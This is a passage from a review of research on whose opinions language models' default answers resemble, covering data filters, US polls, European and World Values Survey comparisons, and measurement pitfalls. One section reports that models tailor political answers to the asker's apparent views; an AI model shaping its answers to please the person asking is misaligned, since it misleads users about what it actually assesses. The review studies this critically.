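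Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters from earlier language-model projects on the websites in their study, six for quality and four for detecting English. For most of the filters, they simulated removing the 10% of pages with the lowest scores and, separately, keeping only the 10% with the highest. A filter that scored all occupations alike would remove or keep about 10% of each occupation's pages. The filter trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 31% of home inspectors' pages in the first simulation and kept 43% of game developers' pages in the second.

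English detectors also favored some groups' pages over others. One widely used detector gave high scores to religious writing. Keeping only the 10% of pages it scored highest would have kept 32% of the pages of people who called themselves Christian. Another detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though the researchers had already limited the data to pages that were probably English. Some of the Asian pages had a translation next to the English text, and others contained names that the detector did not recognize as English.

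The filters did not always favor more privileged groups. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations tended to get lower quality scores, but the relationship was small. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores, and nearly all the filters favored individuals over organizations. Topic often mattered more than region, especially for the quality filters. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone, whereas developers apply several in a row. They note that the best-known commercial models lack the documentation needed to study the combined effect.

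Current open pipelines have more steps, and some let the developer who trains the model make the final choice of documents. For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues extract the main text from each page, identify its language and remove near-duplicates. They then score each document on features such as its length, odd symbols and how much of it is in the identified language. They publish the documents grouped by score and, in 104 languages, label the type of text, such as news or advertising.

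A score based on rules about form can favor some occupations even if it does not use Wikipedia or Reddit as a model of good writing. One filter that Lucy and colleagues tested used rules about length, repetition, symbols and common English words, and removed 42% of jewelry designers' pages and 16% of counsellors' pages. Oepen and colleagues had speakers of 23 languages inspect samples of HPLT 3.0 for pornography, garbled or unnatural text and misidentified languages, but the inspection did not cover who had written the text.

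### Tracing moral explanations back to documents

Counts of authors cannot show which documents matter when a model answers a moral question. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for these documents by starting from a model's answers. They had OLMo 2, an earlier open model in the Olmo family, judge moral dilemmas in six languages and explain its reasoning. They then used OLMoTrace, which searches the model's training data for exact phrases from an answer, and ranked the matching documents by relevance.

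For about 26,000 answers in English, 96.4% of the matched documents came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training. More than 90% came from one large collection of web pages. But pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's text, so most matches would come from it even if the matching phrases were trivial.

Answers in languages other than English drew more on the later stages of training. Pretraining was still the largest source for Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Spanish, but midtraining and post-training accounted for a much larger share of the Russian matches. The web collection that dominated the English results supplied only 18% of the documents for Russian. Farid and colleagues suggest that OLMo 2, a mainly English model, may have got relatively more of its useful material for other languages from the later data. They also suggest that the many worked explanations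 in the later stages may match the model's answers because they are phrased in a similar way.

A matching phrase does not prove that a document caused a judgment, as Farid and colleagues acknowledge. Thousands of unrelated documents may contain a phrase such as "it is important to consider", and a sermon may have changed the model's judgments about duty without sharing any phrase with the answer. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers overlapped with the matched text, mostly in the middle of the explanation and not in the verdict. The overlap was nearly the same for correct and incorrect judgments. Retraining the model without the documents would directly test whether they affected its answers.

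### Why language is a poor guide to culture

The matched documents were usually in the same language as the answer (about 97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish), but the ten web pages that matched Arabic answers most often were mainly in English. Farid and colleagues could not confidently assign a culture to a substantial part of the Arabic and Spanish documents.

Translated text can be in one language but reflect the culture of another. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a corpus of 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all machine-translated from the same pool of 155 million English documents. For many of the smaller European languages, it is the largest open pretraining corpus. A developer who added it would raise those languages' share of the training text without adding any documents written by their speakers.

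Chinese corpora include state-coordinated media, which is written by Chinese speakers but may reflect little of what individual readers believe. Language labels can also be wrong. Inspectors of the HPLT 3.0 dataset found that most of the text labeled Bosnian was in another language, usually Serbian.

People in many countries write in English, so a page's language doesn't show where it was written. India was the third most common country in the *AboutMe* data, but a count of English pages doesn't separate those from Mumbai and those from Manchester. Web addresses rarely help, since country endings such as ".uk" would have identified the location of only about 10% of the websites in that data.

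## Surveys within countries: party, income, age and religion

Pollsters record respondents' income, religion, age, education and party, which web pages rarely reveal about their authors. Researchers can therefore compare a model's answers directly with each group's, without examining the training text. Later studies followed the approach that Santurkar and colleagues took in 2023 with OpinionQA, their collection of questions from Pew's American Trends Panel.

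### Nine models and 60 groups of Americans

OpinionQA has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns to family life. For each question, Santurkar and colleagues calculated how 60 groups of Americans had answered, such as Catholics, widowed people and people with family incomes of $100,000 or more. They then put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, using a prompt that named no group, and measured each model's default stance from its token probabilities. The researchers judged from the companies' disclosures that four of the models were base models and five were tuned.

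Santurkar and colleagues scored how closely each model's answers matched each group's, using a measure based on Wasserstein distance in which 1 is a perfect match, and averaged the scores over all the questions. They left out refusals and put a final option such as "Neither" in the middle of the scale.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. A large group's own answers make up much of the national figure, which brings the two closer, but this has little effect for a group as small as American Hindus.

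The base models all came closest to roughly the same groups: people with low incomes and little schooling, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that similar pools of people wrote the text these models learned from. But Reddit's users, whose links helped to select that kind of text, were much more often liberal than conservative. The base models were also close to people under 30, the only one of these results that fits what researchers know about Reddit's users. One objection is that base models answer survey questions almost at random, which would bring them closest to whichever groups have the most evenly spread answers. The differences between groups were also small. OpenAI's largest base model, davinci, had closeness scores between 0.768 and 0.792 for the five groups from very liberal to very conservative.

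### A move away from everyone

OpenAI's tuned models came closest to the views of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid, but the scores don't show a move towards liberals. The table compares davinci with text-davinci-003, the newest tuned model in the study.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
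| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.694 | −0.093 |
| Atheist | 0.759 | 0.713 | −0.046 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 | −0.095 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 | −0.072 |

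The score fell for all 60 groups, and about twice as far for the very conservative as for the very liberal. The tuned model was therefore closer to liberals only because it had moved away from them less. On a four-option question, a fall of 0.111 means the model's answers are a third of a step further from the group's.

Tuning may not explain the whole drop, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a different base model from davinci. The change from AI21's base model to its tuned model was much smaller. The score for the very conservative fell from 0.805 to 0.778, and the score for the very liberal barely changed (0.780 to 0.782).

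The groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the crowdworkers who gave feedback on InstructGPT, a related OpenAI model. Most of them were young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but do not claim it explains the result, since OpenAI has not published who worked on the models it sells.

The researchers also name people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers as groups that all nine models represent poorly, but their detailed scores are less uniform. The base models matched people over 65 worst of the four age groups, but text-davinci-003 matched them almost as well as it matched people under 30, and slightly better than people aged 50 to 64. When the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options, some of the gap between the youngest and oldest groups returned (0.690 and 0.673).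 Eight models matched widowed people worse than married people, and the ninth matched both equally well. Many widowed people are also old, so this may not be a separate effect.

Religious attendance made little difference to the base models. All four matched people who attend services more than once a week very slightly better than people who never attend, while all five tuned models matched people who never attend better. The gap was largest in text-davinci-002, which scored 0.750 for the most frequent attenders and 0.768 for those who never attend.

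### Collapse onto the most common answer

Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas even people in the same party disagree. This probably explains much of its low score. In the invented poll about business executives, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% of people chose the four options. A model that always gave the most popular answer would be at a distance of 0.70 from them and score 0.77, lower than the 0.87 for a model that gave each option 25%.

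To find out whose answers the model had collapsed onto, Santurkar and colleagues made an exaggerated version of each group. If $D(i)$ is the share of the group that chose option $i$, the exaggerated share is

$$D_T(i) = \frac{D(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j D(j)^{1/T}}$$

Setting $T = 1$ leaves a group's answers unchanged, while $T = 0.001$, the value used in the study, moves practically the whole group to its most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 resembled these exaggerated versions of liberals and moderates, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was more than 99%. Many Democrats hold views to which the model gave almost no probability, so looking only at its top answers would overstate how well it matches Democrats.

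An experiment with newer models suggests how tuning could have this effect. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used OpinionQA questions whose most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They tuned three base models on mixtures that ranged from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. On reworded versions of the training questions, all the models leaned further toward one group than their training examples did. The lean carried over to questions the training had not covered, but it was smaller. The amplification was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering, and it depended on the training method. A modest majority among OpenAI's annotators could therefore have produced a much more one-sided model, but nobody outside the company knows how the annotators answered.

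The lean in OpinionQA also varied by topic. For example, both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on religion. Santurkar and colleagues calculated the share of topics on which the group closest to a model was also the closest to it overall. Averaged over traits such as income and ideology, this share ranged from 39% to 62% across models.

Small changes in the prompt can shift a model's score as much as comparing it with a different group does. On a subset of 500 questions, davinci's match with the whole public rose from 0.793 to 0.852 when the prompt included an example of the question format. The ranking of the groups stayed broadly the same, so it is more trustworthy than any single score. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group raised most scores modestly, but the differences between groups remained.

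### Party in newer models

The models in that study are obsolete, but GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, shows a similar partisan gap. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.718 for Democrats and 0.679 for Republicans. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), which uses almost the same questions and the same kind of measure, reports 0.709 and 0.662 for GPT-4.1.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models from five developers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,540 of the Pew questions. Depending on the model, answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 57% to 63% of all the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divide the parties most. These percentages do not measure how much closer the answers were.

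The models' lean depended heavily on who seemed to be asking. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time by default. This fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and rose to 85–93% when it began with the equivalent sentence from a progressive Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that models adjust their answers to the likely asker, and that a bare survey question suggests that the asker is an academic who would prefer a liberal answer. When they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear, the models by default named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11%. As they acknowledge, a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence. They also accept that the sentence about being a conservative Republican could work as an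 instruction to answer like one, and that this probably explains part of the shift.

The default lean persisted with some other askers. The answers hardly changed when the user was introduced as an academic researcher, and they moved only slightly to the right when the user was introduced as an "ordinary American" or a retiree. A user who gives no hint of their politics therefore gets answers with this lean, but one who mentions being a conservative Republican may never see it.

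### Education, income and religion

Evidence on other traits is thinner. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared two small open models with more than 2,300 American respondents to the World Values Survey. For each of 31 questions, they scored how close the model's answer was to the respondent's on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt gave no personal details, both models' answers were closest to those of people with higher education, with average scores of 0.632 and 0.642. The averages were 0.611 and 0.615 for people with a middle level of education, and 0.590 and 0.584 for the least educated, a group of only 45 people. Random guessing would have scored about 0.54 for all three groups, so the differences did not arise because educated people's answers were easier to match by chance.

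The pattern by income was less clear in the same data. People with low incomes had lower scores than people with medium incomes, but people with high incomes scored no higher than those with medium incomes. There was almost no pattern by age. One model scored 0.620 for people in their twenties and 0.623 for people over 60, which does not support the idea that models generally represent older people badly.

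The broadest evidence on current models comes from Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put 47 questions on values and opinions to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, and its most frequent answer became its position. For a respondent who chose $a_p$ and a model that chose $a_m$ on a scale with $R$ points, the score is

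$$1 - \frac{|a_p - a_m|}{R}$$

so a model that is one step away from the respondent on a five-point scale scores 0.8. Averaging over questions gives each respondent one score for each model.

On average, people with more education, higher incomes or white-collar jobs were closer to the models, as were people who had grown up without financial difficulties. The gap between those who felt best off and those who felt worst off was 0.0385, or about a fifth of a step on a five-point scale. The pattern is clear across 50,000 people, but we can infer little from it about any one person. People living on farms or in the countryside were closer to the models than people in big cities, so the models' answers did not simply match those of the urban middle class.

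Closeness to the models varied more by religion than by any other social trait. Less religious people were generally closer. Among denominations, Protestants were the closest and Muslim and Eastern Orthodox respondents the furthest, with a gap of 0.051. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions on gay rights and gender equality account for much of this, since most models either refused to answer them or supported equal rights. Geography may also account for some of it, because these averages pool all the countries, and Orthodox Christians and Protestants mostly live in different ones.

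The study probably understates some divisions, because it dropped eight questions that at least one model had refused all 20 times. One asked respondents to place themselves on a left–right scale, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. The most capable models in OpinionQA had rarely refused, with text-davinci-003 doing so about 2% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer 21% of the time.

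The models' overall scores don't reliably show which model is most representative, because middle answers are never very far from anyone's and so can raise a model's score. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, at 0.745, and GPT-5.5 had one of the lowest, at 0.581, but Opus 4.7 often chose the middle of the scale.

### Patterns that change with the model and the topic

In Europe, the youngest and oldest respondents had the lowest average scores across the ten models. But this average can mislead, because the individual models had quite different age patterns. Wightman and colleagues conclude that how well a model matches the young or the old depends mainly on the model.

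Heavy internet users scored above average for closeness to the models, but so did the people who spend the least time online. This is puzzling, because heavy users should be the closest if the people who write most of the web have the most influence on models. However, hours online are only a rough guide to how much someone writes, and more than a fifth of respondents had no data on this question.

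*Machine Bias* (2025) argues more generally against looking for one favored group. It reports that models have a strong bias on each topic, which varies randomly from one topic to the next. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) reproduced that study's results and extended it to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. The prompts had models answer questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust as members of more than 600 groups, defined by country, age, sex, education, work and marital status. The results therefore concern steerability, not default stances.

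The models' answers were fairly close to each group's on average, with a median accuracy of 0.83 out of 1. But da Silva and colleagues also tested whether the same groups differed most in the survey and in the models' answers. They ranked every pair of groups by the distance between them in each, then compared the rankings. The median correlation was about 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even when a model's answers varied enough between groups, the differences were usually between the wrong groups.

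This result comes from only four questions and a different kind of prompt, so it does not disprove the education gap in models' default answers. It is consistent with OpinionQA's finding that the group a model matches most closely often changes with the topic. A model that answers like a liberal graduate on gun control may match someone quite different on religion.

### Country and social position

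Wightman and colleagues also tested whether a person's country or social position better predicts closeness to a model. They fitted statistical models to the individual scores, using country alone, 15 social traits alone, and both together. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the language model, which was at least as much as all 15 traits combined. Country and traits together explained between 28% and 43%, so each explains some variation that the other does not.

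The gap between Sweden, the closest country, and Bulgaria, the furthest, was 0.090, wider than the gap between groups on any single social trait. Part of this gap could exist because some countries have more graduates or religious people than others. The researchers therefore reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix. The spread between countries barely shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

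For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium 3.5, country explained much less on the 21 questions about personal values, such as the importance of tradition or of helping others, than on the full set of questions. For Claude Opus 4.6, country still explained far more than the social traits did on these 21 questions. The full set also covered topics such as climate change, European integration and gay rights, where answers may reflect a country's politics and media as well as its people's basic values.

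## Surveys across countries: how Western the default answers are

Sweden and Bulgaria, the closest and furthest countries in the European study, are fairly similar by world standards. Since 2023, researchers have compared models with people in a much wider range of countries, mostly using the World Values Survey. They have generally found that when the prompt names no country, models answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people in most of Africa and the Middle East. But "Western" is only a rough description of this pattern, and the studies differ on whose answers the models match best.

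### Three early studies

For *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's GPT models each World Values Survey question 1,000 times, to get a sample about as large as a country's. After cleaning the data, they had 262 variables. For each of 65 nations, they correlated people's average answers with the model's. A high correlation means the model tended to give high scores on the same items as that nation's people.

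Atari and colleagues then tested whether this similarity depended on a nation's cultural distance from the United States, using other researchers' estimates for 49 of the nations. Similarity tended to fall as distance grew. The correlation was −0.70, which means that cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation between nations (r² = 0.49). When they grouped the nations by their answers, the model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

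Income per head and the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, predicted the model's similarity to a nation better than cultural distance did. Each had a correlation of 0.85 with that similarity. These figures alone don't establish whether the model's answers are typical of Western countries in particular or of developed countries in general.

The Western lean also appeared in a task that didn't ask for opinions. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. Across 20 such sets of three words, the model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

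Durmus and colleagues used more questions and compared whole opinion distributions instead of averages. Their set, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, of which 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the rest from the World Values Survey. They scored similarity with Jensen–Shannon distance, which, like total variation, ignores the order of the answer options. By default, the Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers were surprised that the amount of training on human feedback did not strongly affect whose opinions the model matched.

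A model's answers can differ considerably even from those of the population they most resemble. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "A strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. On this option, the 40-point gap between the model and Americans was nearly as large as the 42-point gap between Americans and Russians.

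Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five GPT models only the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They asked the questions in ten slightly different wordings, averaged the results, and placed each model on the map among 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. All five models leaned clearly towards self-expression values. They varied more on the traditional–secular axis, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers and GPT-4 Turbo gave more traditional ones.

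Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as "an average human being". The prompt names no country, so the answers count as a default stance here, but a model could also take it as a request to estimate what most people think. If so, the estimate was poor, because the answers resembled those of Finland, one of the more secular and self-expressive countries in the world.

The three studies agree more on which countries' answers are furthest from the models' than on which are closest. The closest match was the United States, Finland, Sweden or Australia, depending on the questions and the model. The furthest countries were nearly always poorer and more religious.

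### Do Chinese models give Chinese answers?

Nearly all of this evidence came from models made by American companies. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared ten American models with ten Chinese ones, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu. It used two questionnaires. One has 36 statements on six moral themes, such as care, loyalty and purity, and asks how well each statement describes the respondent. The other has 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are ever justifiable.

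Each model answered every question 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. The researchers compared the English answers with those of Americans and the Chinese answers with those of Chinese people. They rescaled the ratings of every person and model to the same average and spread, then scored the match by cosine similarity, which after this rescaling equals an ordinary correlation. The score therefore depends on which items a respondent rates higher than others, and ignores whether the respondent tends to rate everything high or low.

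On both questionnaires, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the average similarity between the models' answers and people's was 0.30 lower for Chinese people than for Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the models' country of origin made no detectable difference. The World Values Survey comparison leaves out five models, two of them Chinese, because they refused some questions all 20 times.

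A few topics produced much of the gap. Americans and the models both gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others, while Chinese people gave these only average ratings. Like Americans, the models also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese people did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

Haslett and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. They mention the large share of English text on the web and the tuning of models to be harmless. Chinese developers may also have trained on text that American models wrote, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek.

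The title overstates the result a little. The study compared models with only two nationalities, and a model that is closer to Americans than to Chinese people could be even closer to Swedes. The study also left out politics, because the World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to some questions about political regimes. The Chinese government requires models to embody socialist values, and that rule would probably affect answers about government more than answers about casual sex.

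### Why another audit found the opposite

Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that Western models consistently put individualistic values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favored relational values such as harmony. This matches a contrast psychologists often draw between Americans and Chinese people. MIT Sloan illustrates it with a group meeting where one person voices a dissenting opinion and another holds back to keep the peace.

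The two findings can both be true, because Kan and colleagues' result is about how two groups of models differ from each other, while Haslett and colleagues' is about which people the models resemble. Suppose that on an individualism scale from 0 to 100, Americans average 80 and Chinese people 30, while American models score 85 and Chinese models 70. The Chinese models are then less individualistic than the American ones, but still much closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

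The scores also depend on which topics the questionnaire covers. Haslett and colleagues recalculated them, leaving out one moral theme at a time. Removing the statements about care raised the models' similarity to Chinese people relative to Americans, while removing those about authority or loyalty lowered it. All the models would therefore have looked more Chinese on a questionnaire mostly about loyalty and respect for authority, and more American on one mostly about care.

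Scoring can also turn a small difference between models into a large one. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) had two American and two Chinese models agree or disagree with 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They scored the answers on six cultural dimensions devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. In their main comparison, the American and Chinese models followed the same trends as American and Chinese people on all six dimensions.

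That comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models had given different answers, and stretched the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Dropping the statements they agreed on was bound to make the groups look further apart. The table gives the average scores on all the relevant statements for three of the dimensions, with each model answering in its home language. Scores can range from −2 to +2, and a positive score means more individualism, more acceptance of unequal power, or more approval of enjoying life freely.

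| Model | Language | Individualism | Acceptance of unequal power | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | English | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3 | English | 0.35 | −0.52 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese | 0.13 | −0.43 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Chinese | 0.13 | −0.04 | −0.70 |

The Chinese models are slightly less individualistic than the American ones, but all four have positive scores, and GPT-4.1 scores only 0.02 above the Chinese pair. On the other two dimensions, the models do not divide by country. In Hofstede's surveys, Chinese people are fairly accepting of hierarchy and restrained about pleasure. Qwen fits this description, while DeepSeek is the most indulgent of the four and one of the two least accepting of unequal power.

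Language could also have contributed to the differences in the main comparison, because the American models answered in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese. Its effect was probably small, since few scores changed significantly when Negru and colleagues switched the languages. A bigger concern is that models from the same four families labeled which answers were individualistic or indulgent. Four people checked a sample of these labels and mostly agreed with them.

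Models from the same part of the world can also differ a lot. According to *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025), Mistral's French models matched values across cultures significantly better than Meta's American Llama 3 models. Negru and colleagues had only two models from each country, so they could not tell whether a difference came from the country or the company.

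### Individualism in personal advice

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they give them questionnaires. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dilemmas included an arranged marriage, an unhappy marriage, and an eldest child's wish to work abroad while aging parents need help. Two other language models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

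Most of the prompts included a sentence such as "I am from India", so they did not measure a default stance. The closest thing to a default is the advice given when prompts used a country's main language without naming the country. For eight of the nine countries tested this way, that advice was rated between 3.90 and 4.17 on average, which is clearly on the individualist side. The exception was the advice in Hindi, which averaged 3.15. The models were less individualistic about work and tended to advise caution when a user wanted to tell a manager that a decision was wrong.

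Jeripity Venkata also reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist on average than people's values in the countries concerned. The reported gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, while for Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist. These figures are hard to trust because the World Values Survey benchmarks behind them look wrong. China's benchmark for deference to authority is 1.00, which the paper describes as the lowest score the question allows. A national average can be that low only if every respondent gives the lowest-scoring answer.

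The benchmark for divorce comes from survey question 45, but Haslett and colleagues, who used the same wave of the survey, list divorce as question 185. The benchmark also makes Germans look much less accepting of divorce (2.35) than South Koreans (3.67). The size of the gap in each country depends on these benchmarks, but the finding that models give individualist advice does not.

The wording of the dilemmas could also explain part of the lean. The student whose parents chose the degree hates it "deeply" and feels "suffocated every day", and the newly married woman says she does not want to give up her career. An adviser who cares a lot about family duty might still tell these two people to follow their own wishes. Researchers would need advice from people in each country on the same dilemmas to know how far the models depart from local values, and this study had none.

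### Wealth, East Asia and Russia

The five traits in WEIRD are hard to separate because rich countries also tend to have more schooling and more industry. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tried to separate them. They put 47 World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, and measured the Wasserstein distance between its answers and those of people in 64 countries and territories. They then scored each country separately on each trait, using measures such as average years of schooling for "educated" and national income per head for "rich".

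Taken one at a time, all five were associated with a closer match to the model's default answers. When Qi and colleagues put all five into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant, only wealth (−0.47) and being Western (−0.32) remained significant. A negative coefficient means a smaller distance. The larger coefficient for wealth fits Atari and colleagues' finding that income predicted similarity better than cultural distance from the United States did.

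The evidence for a wealth effect comes from a single old model, and the regression pooled default answers with answers to prompts that named a country. The Western effect was only just significant (p = 0.047), and it depends on which countries count as Western. Qi and colleagues classified countries using the political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of civilizations, which puts the Philippines in the West.

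They also looked for signs that a country's share of the training text explained the match. The number of internet users in a country was unrelated to how closely the model matched its people. This is only limited evidence against the text-volume explanation, because the number of users doesn't measure how much text a country produces. A rating of internet freedom did explain part of why the model matched rich and Western countries more closely. Free countries may produce more text that reflects what people think, but as Qi and colleagues point out, they may also supply more of the annotators who help tune models.

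The most surprising result was that the model represented East Asia and Russia about as well as it represented English-speaking countries and Western Europe. This result comes from sorting the countries into four clusters by how well the model matched them on each question. Of the two well-matched clusters, one held the major East Asian countries and Russia, and the other held the English-speaking countries along with parts of Western Europe and Latin America.

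But this analysis used only the answers the model gave when told to act as a person from each country, so it measures how well the model can be steered, not its default stance. It is therefore compatible with Haslett and colleagues' finding about default answers. The clusters are a reason not to treat China or Japan as representative of the whole non-Western world, because a comparison between Americans and Chinese people leaves out the poorer countries that models match worst.

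### What a country average hides

Atari et al. and Tao et al. both compared the model with national averages, but an average can be far from almost everyone's answer. If half of a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5. A model that always answers 5 or 6 will look like a near-perfect match, although nobody there gave either answer. Durmus et al. avoided this problem by comparing the full distribution of answers, but a distribution for a whole country still does not show which groups within it the model resembles.

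Values differ widely within countries. In the European study, country explained at most 28% of the variation in how close people were to a model. Haslett and colleagues found that the average Chinese ratings on the moral questionnaire were slightly more similar to the ratings of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The models' ratings were much closer to Americans' than these averages were, so the models do lean American, but Chinese people's own ratings on that questionnaire varied widely.

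National figures don't show whether a model's default answers resemble those of a particular group within a country, such as graduates in Lagos. A model may seem far from Nigeria overall but be close to some Nigerians, or seem close to the United States but be far from many Americans.

Correlations across countries also give every country equal weight. Pakistan has roughly 70 times as many people as Uruguay, but each is a single point in Atari and colleagues' data. The correlation of −0.70 measures how similarity changes from country to country, not what share of the world's people a model's answers resemble. Estimating that share would require weighting each country by its population.

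### Why closeness on a two-axis map can mislead

The Inglehart–Welzel map makes it tempting to say that GPT-4o has Finnish values. The map reduces ten answers to two numbers, and each number is a weighted sum:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{10} a_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is how far the answer to question $i$ is from the average country's, in standard deviations, and $a_i$ is the weight of that question on the axis. Different answers can give the same sum. Suppose happiness, trust in other people and acceptance of homosexuality each had a weight of 1. A country one standard deviation above average in both happiness and trust would score 2, and so would a model that was average on both but two standard deviations above average in acceptance of homosexuality.

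The map also leaves out everything the ten questions do not cover. When Atari and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their 262 variables, the two main axes captured only 34.3% of the variation. The model was close to WEIRD nations on those two axes, but on the third and fourth it was an outlier compared with every human population in the survey.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' study with 12 models, including four from China. All ten models they could place on the map fell in its self-expression half, but the models were far apart within that half. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini were about 3.1 units apart, more than GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study (2.42).

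Some of the models' answers were also more extreme than any country's average could realistically be. When the prompt had a neutral tone, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two other models rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time, an average a country could reach only if every person chose 10.

A single model's position could also shift with the tone of the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote the instructions in neutral, friendly and combative tones and kept the survey questions the same. Changing the tone moved one Mistral model by 2.41 units but hardly moved one of the Qwen models. Small differences, such as GPT-4o's 0.20 units from Finland, therefore mean little, while a distance of 4.10 from Jordan is harder to explain by the wording of a prompt.

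Two models had no position on the map because they refused some of the questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 did not answer those on homosexuality and abortion, which divide countries sharply. AceGPT, a model tuned for Arabic speakers, did not answer the one on national pride, so it could not be used to test whether tuning on Arabic text moves a model towards Arab countries. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western lean may come as much from the test, which was ten questions in English, as from the training text. Haslett and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, because they found the lean with different questions and in Chinese as well.

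Comparisons between models are more reliable than their exact positions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two defensible courses of action in everyday scenarios designed around the same two axes. Changing the topic or the model's assigned role moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. A claim that one model gives more secular answers than another is therefore safer than a claim that either answers like people in Finland.

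## What a model can represent beyond its default

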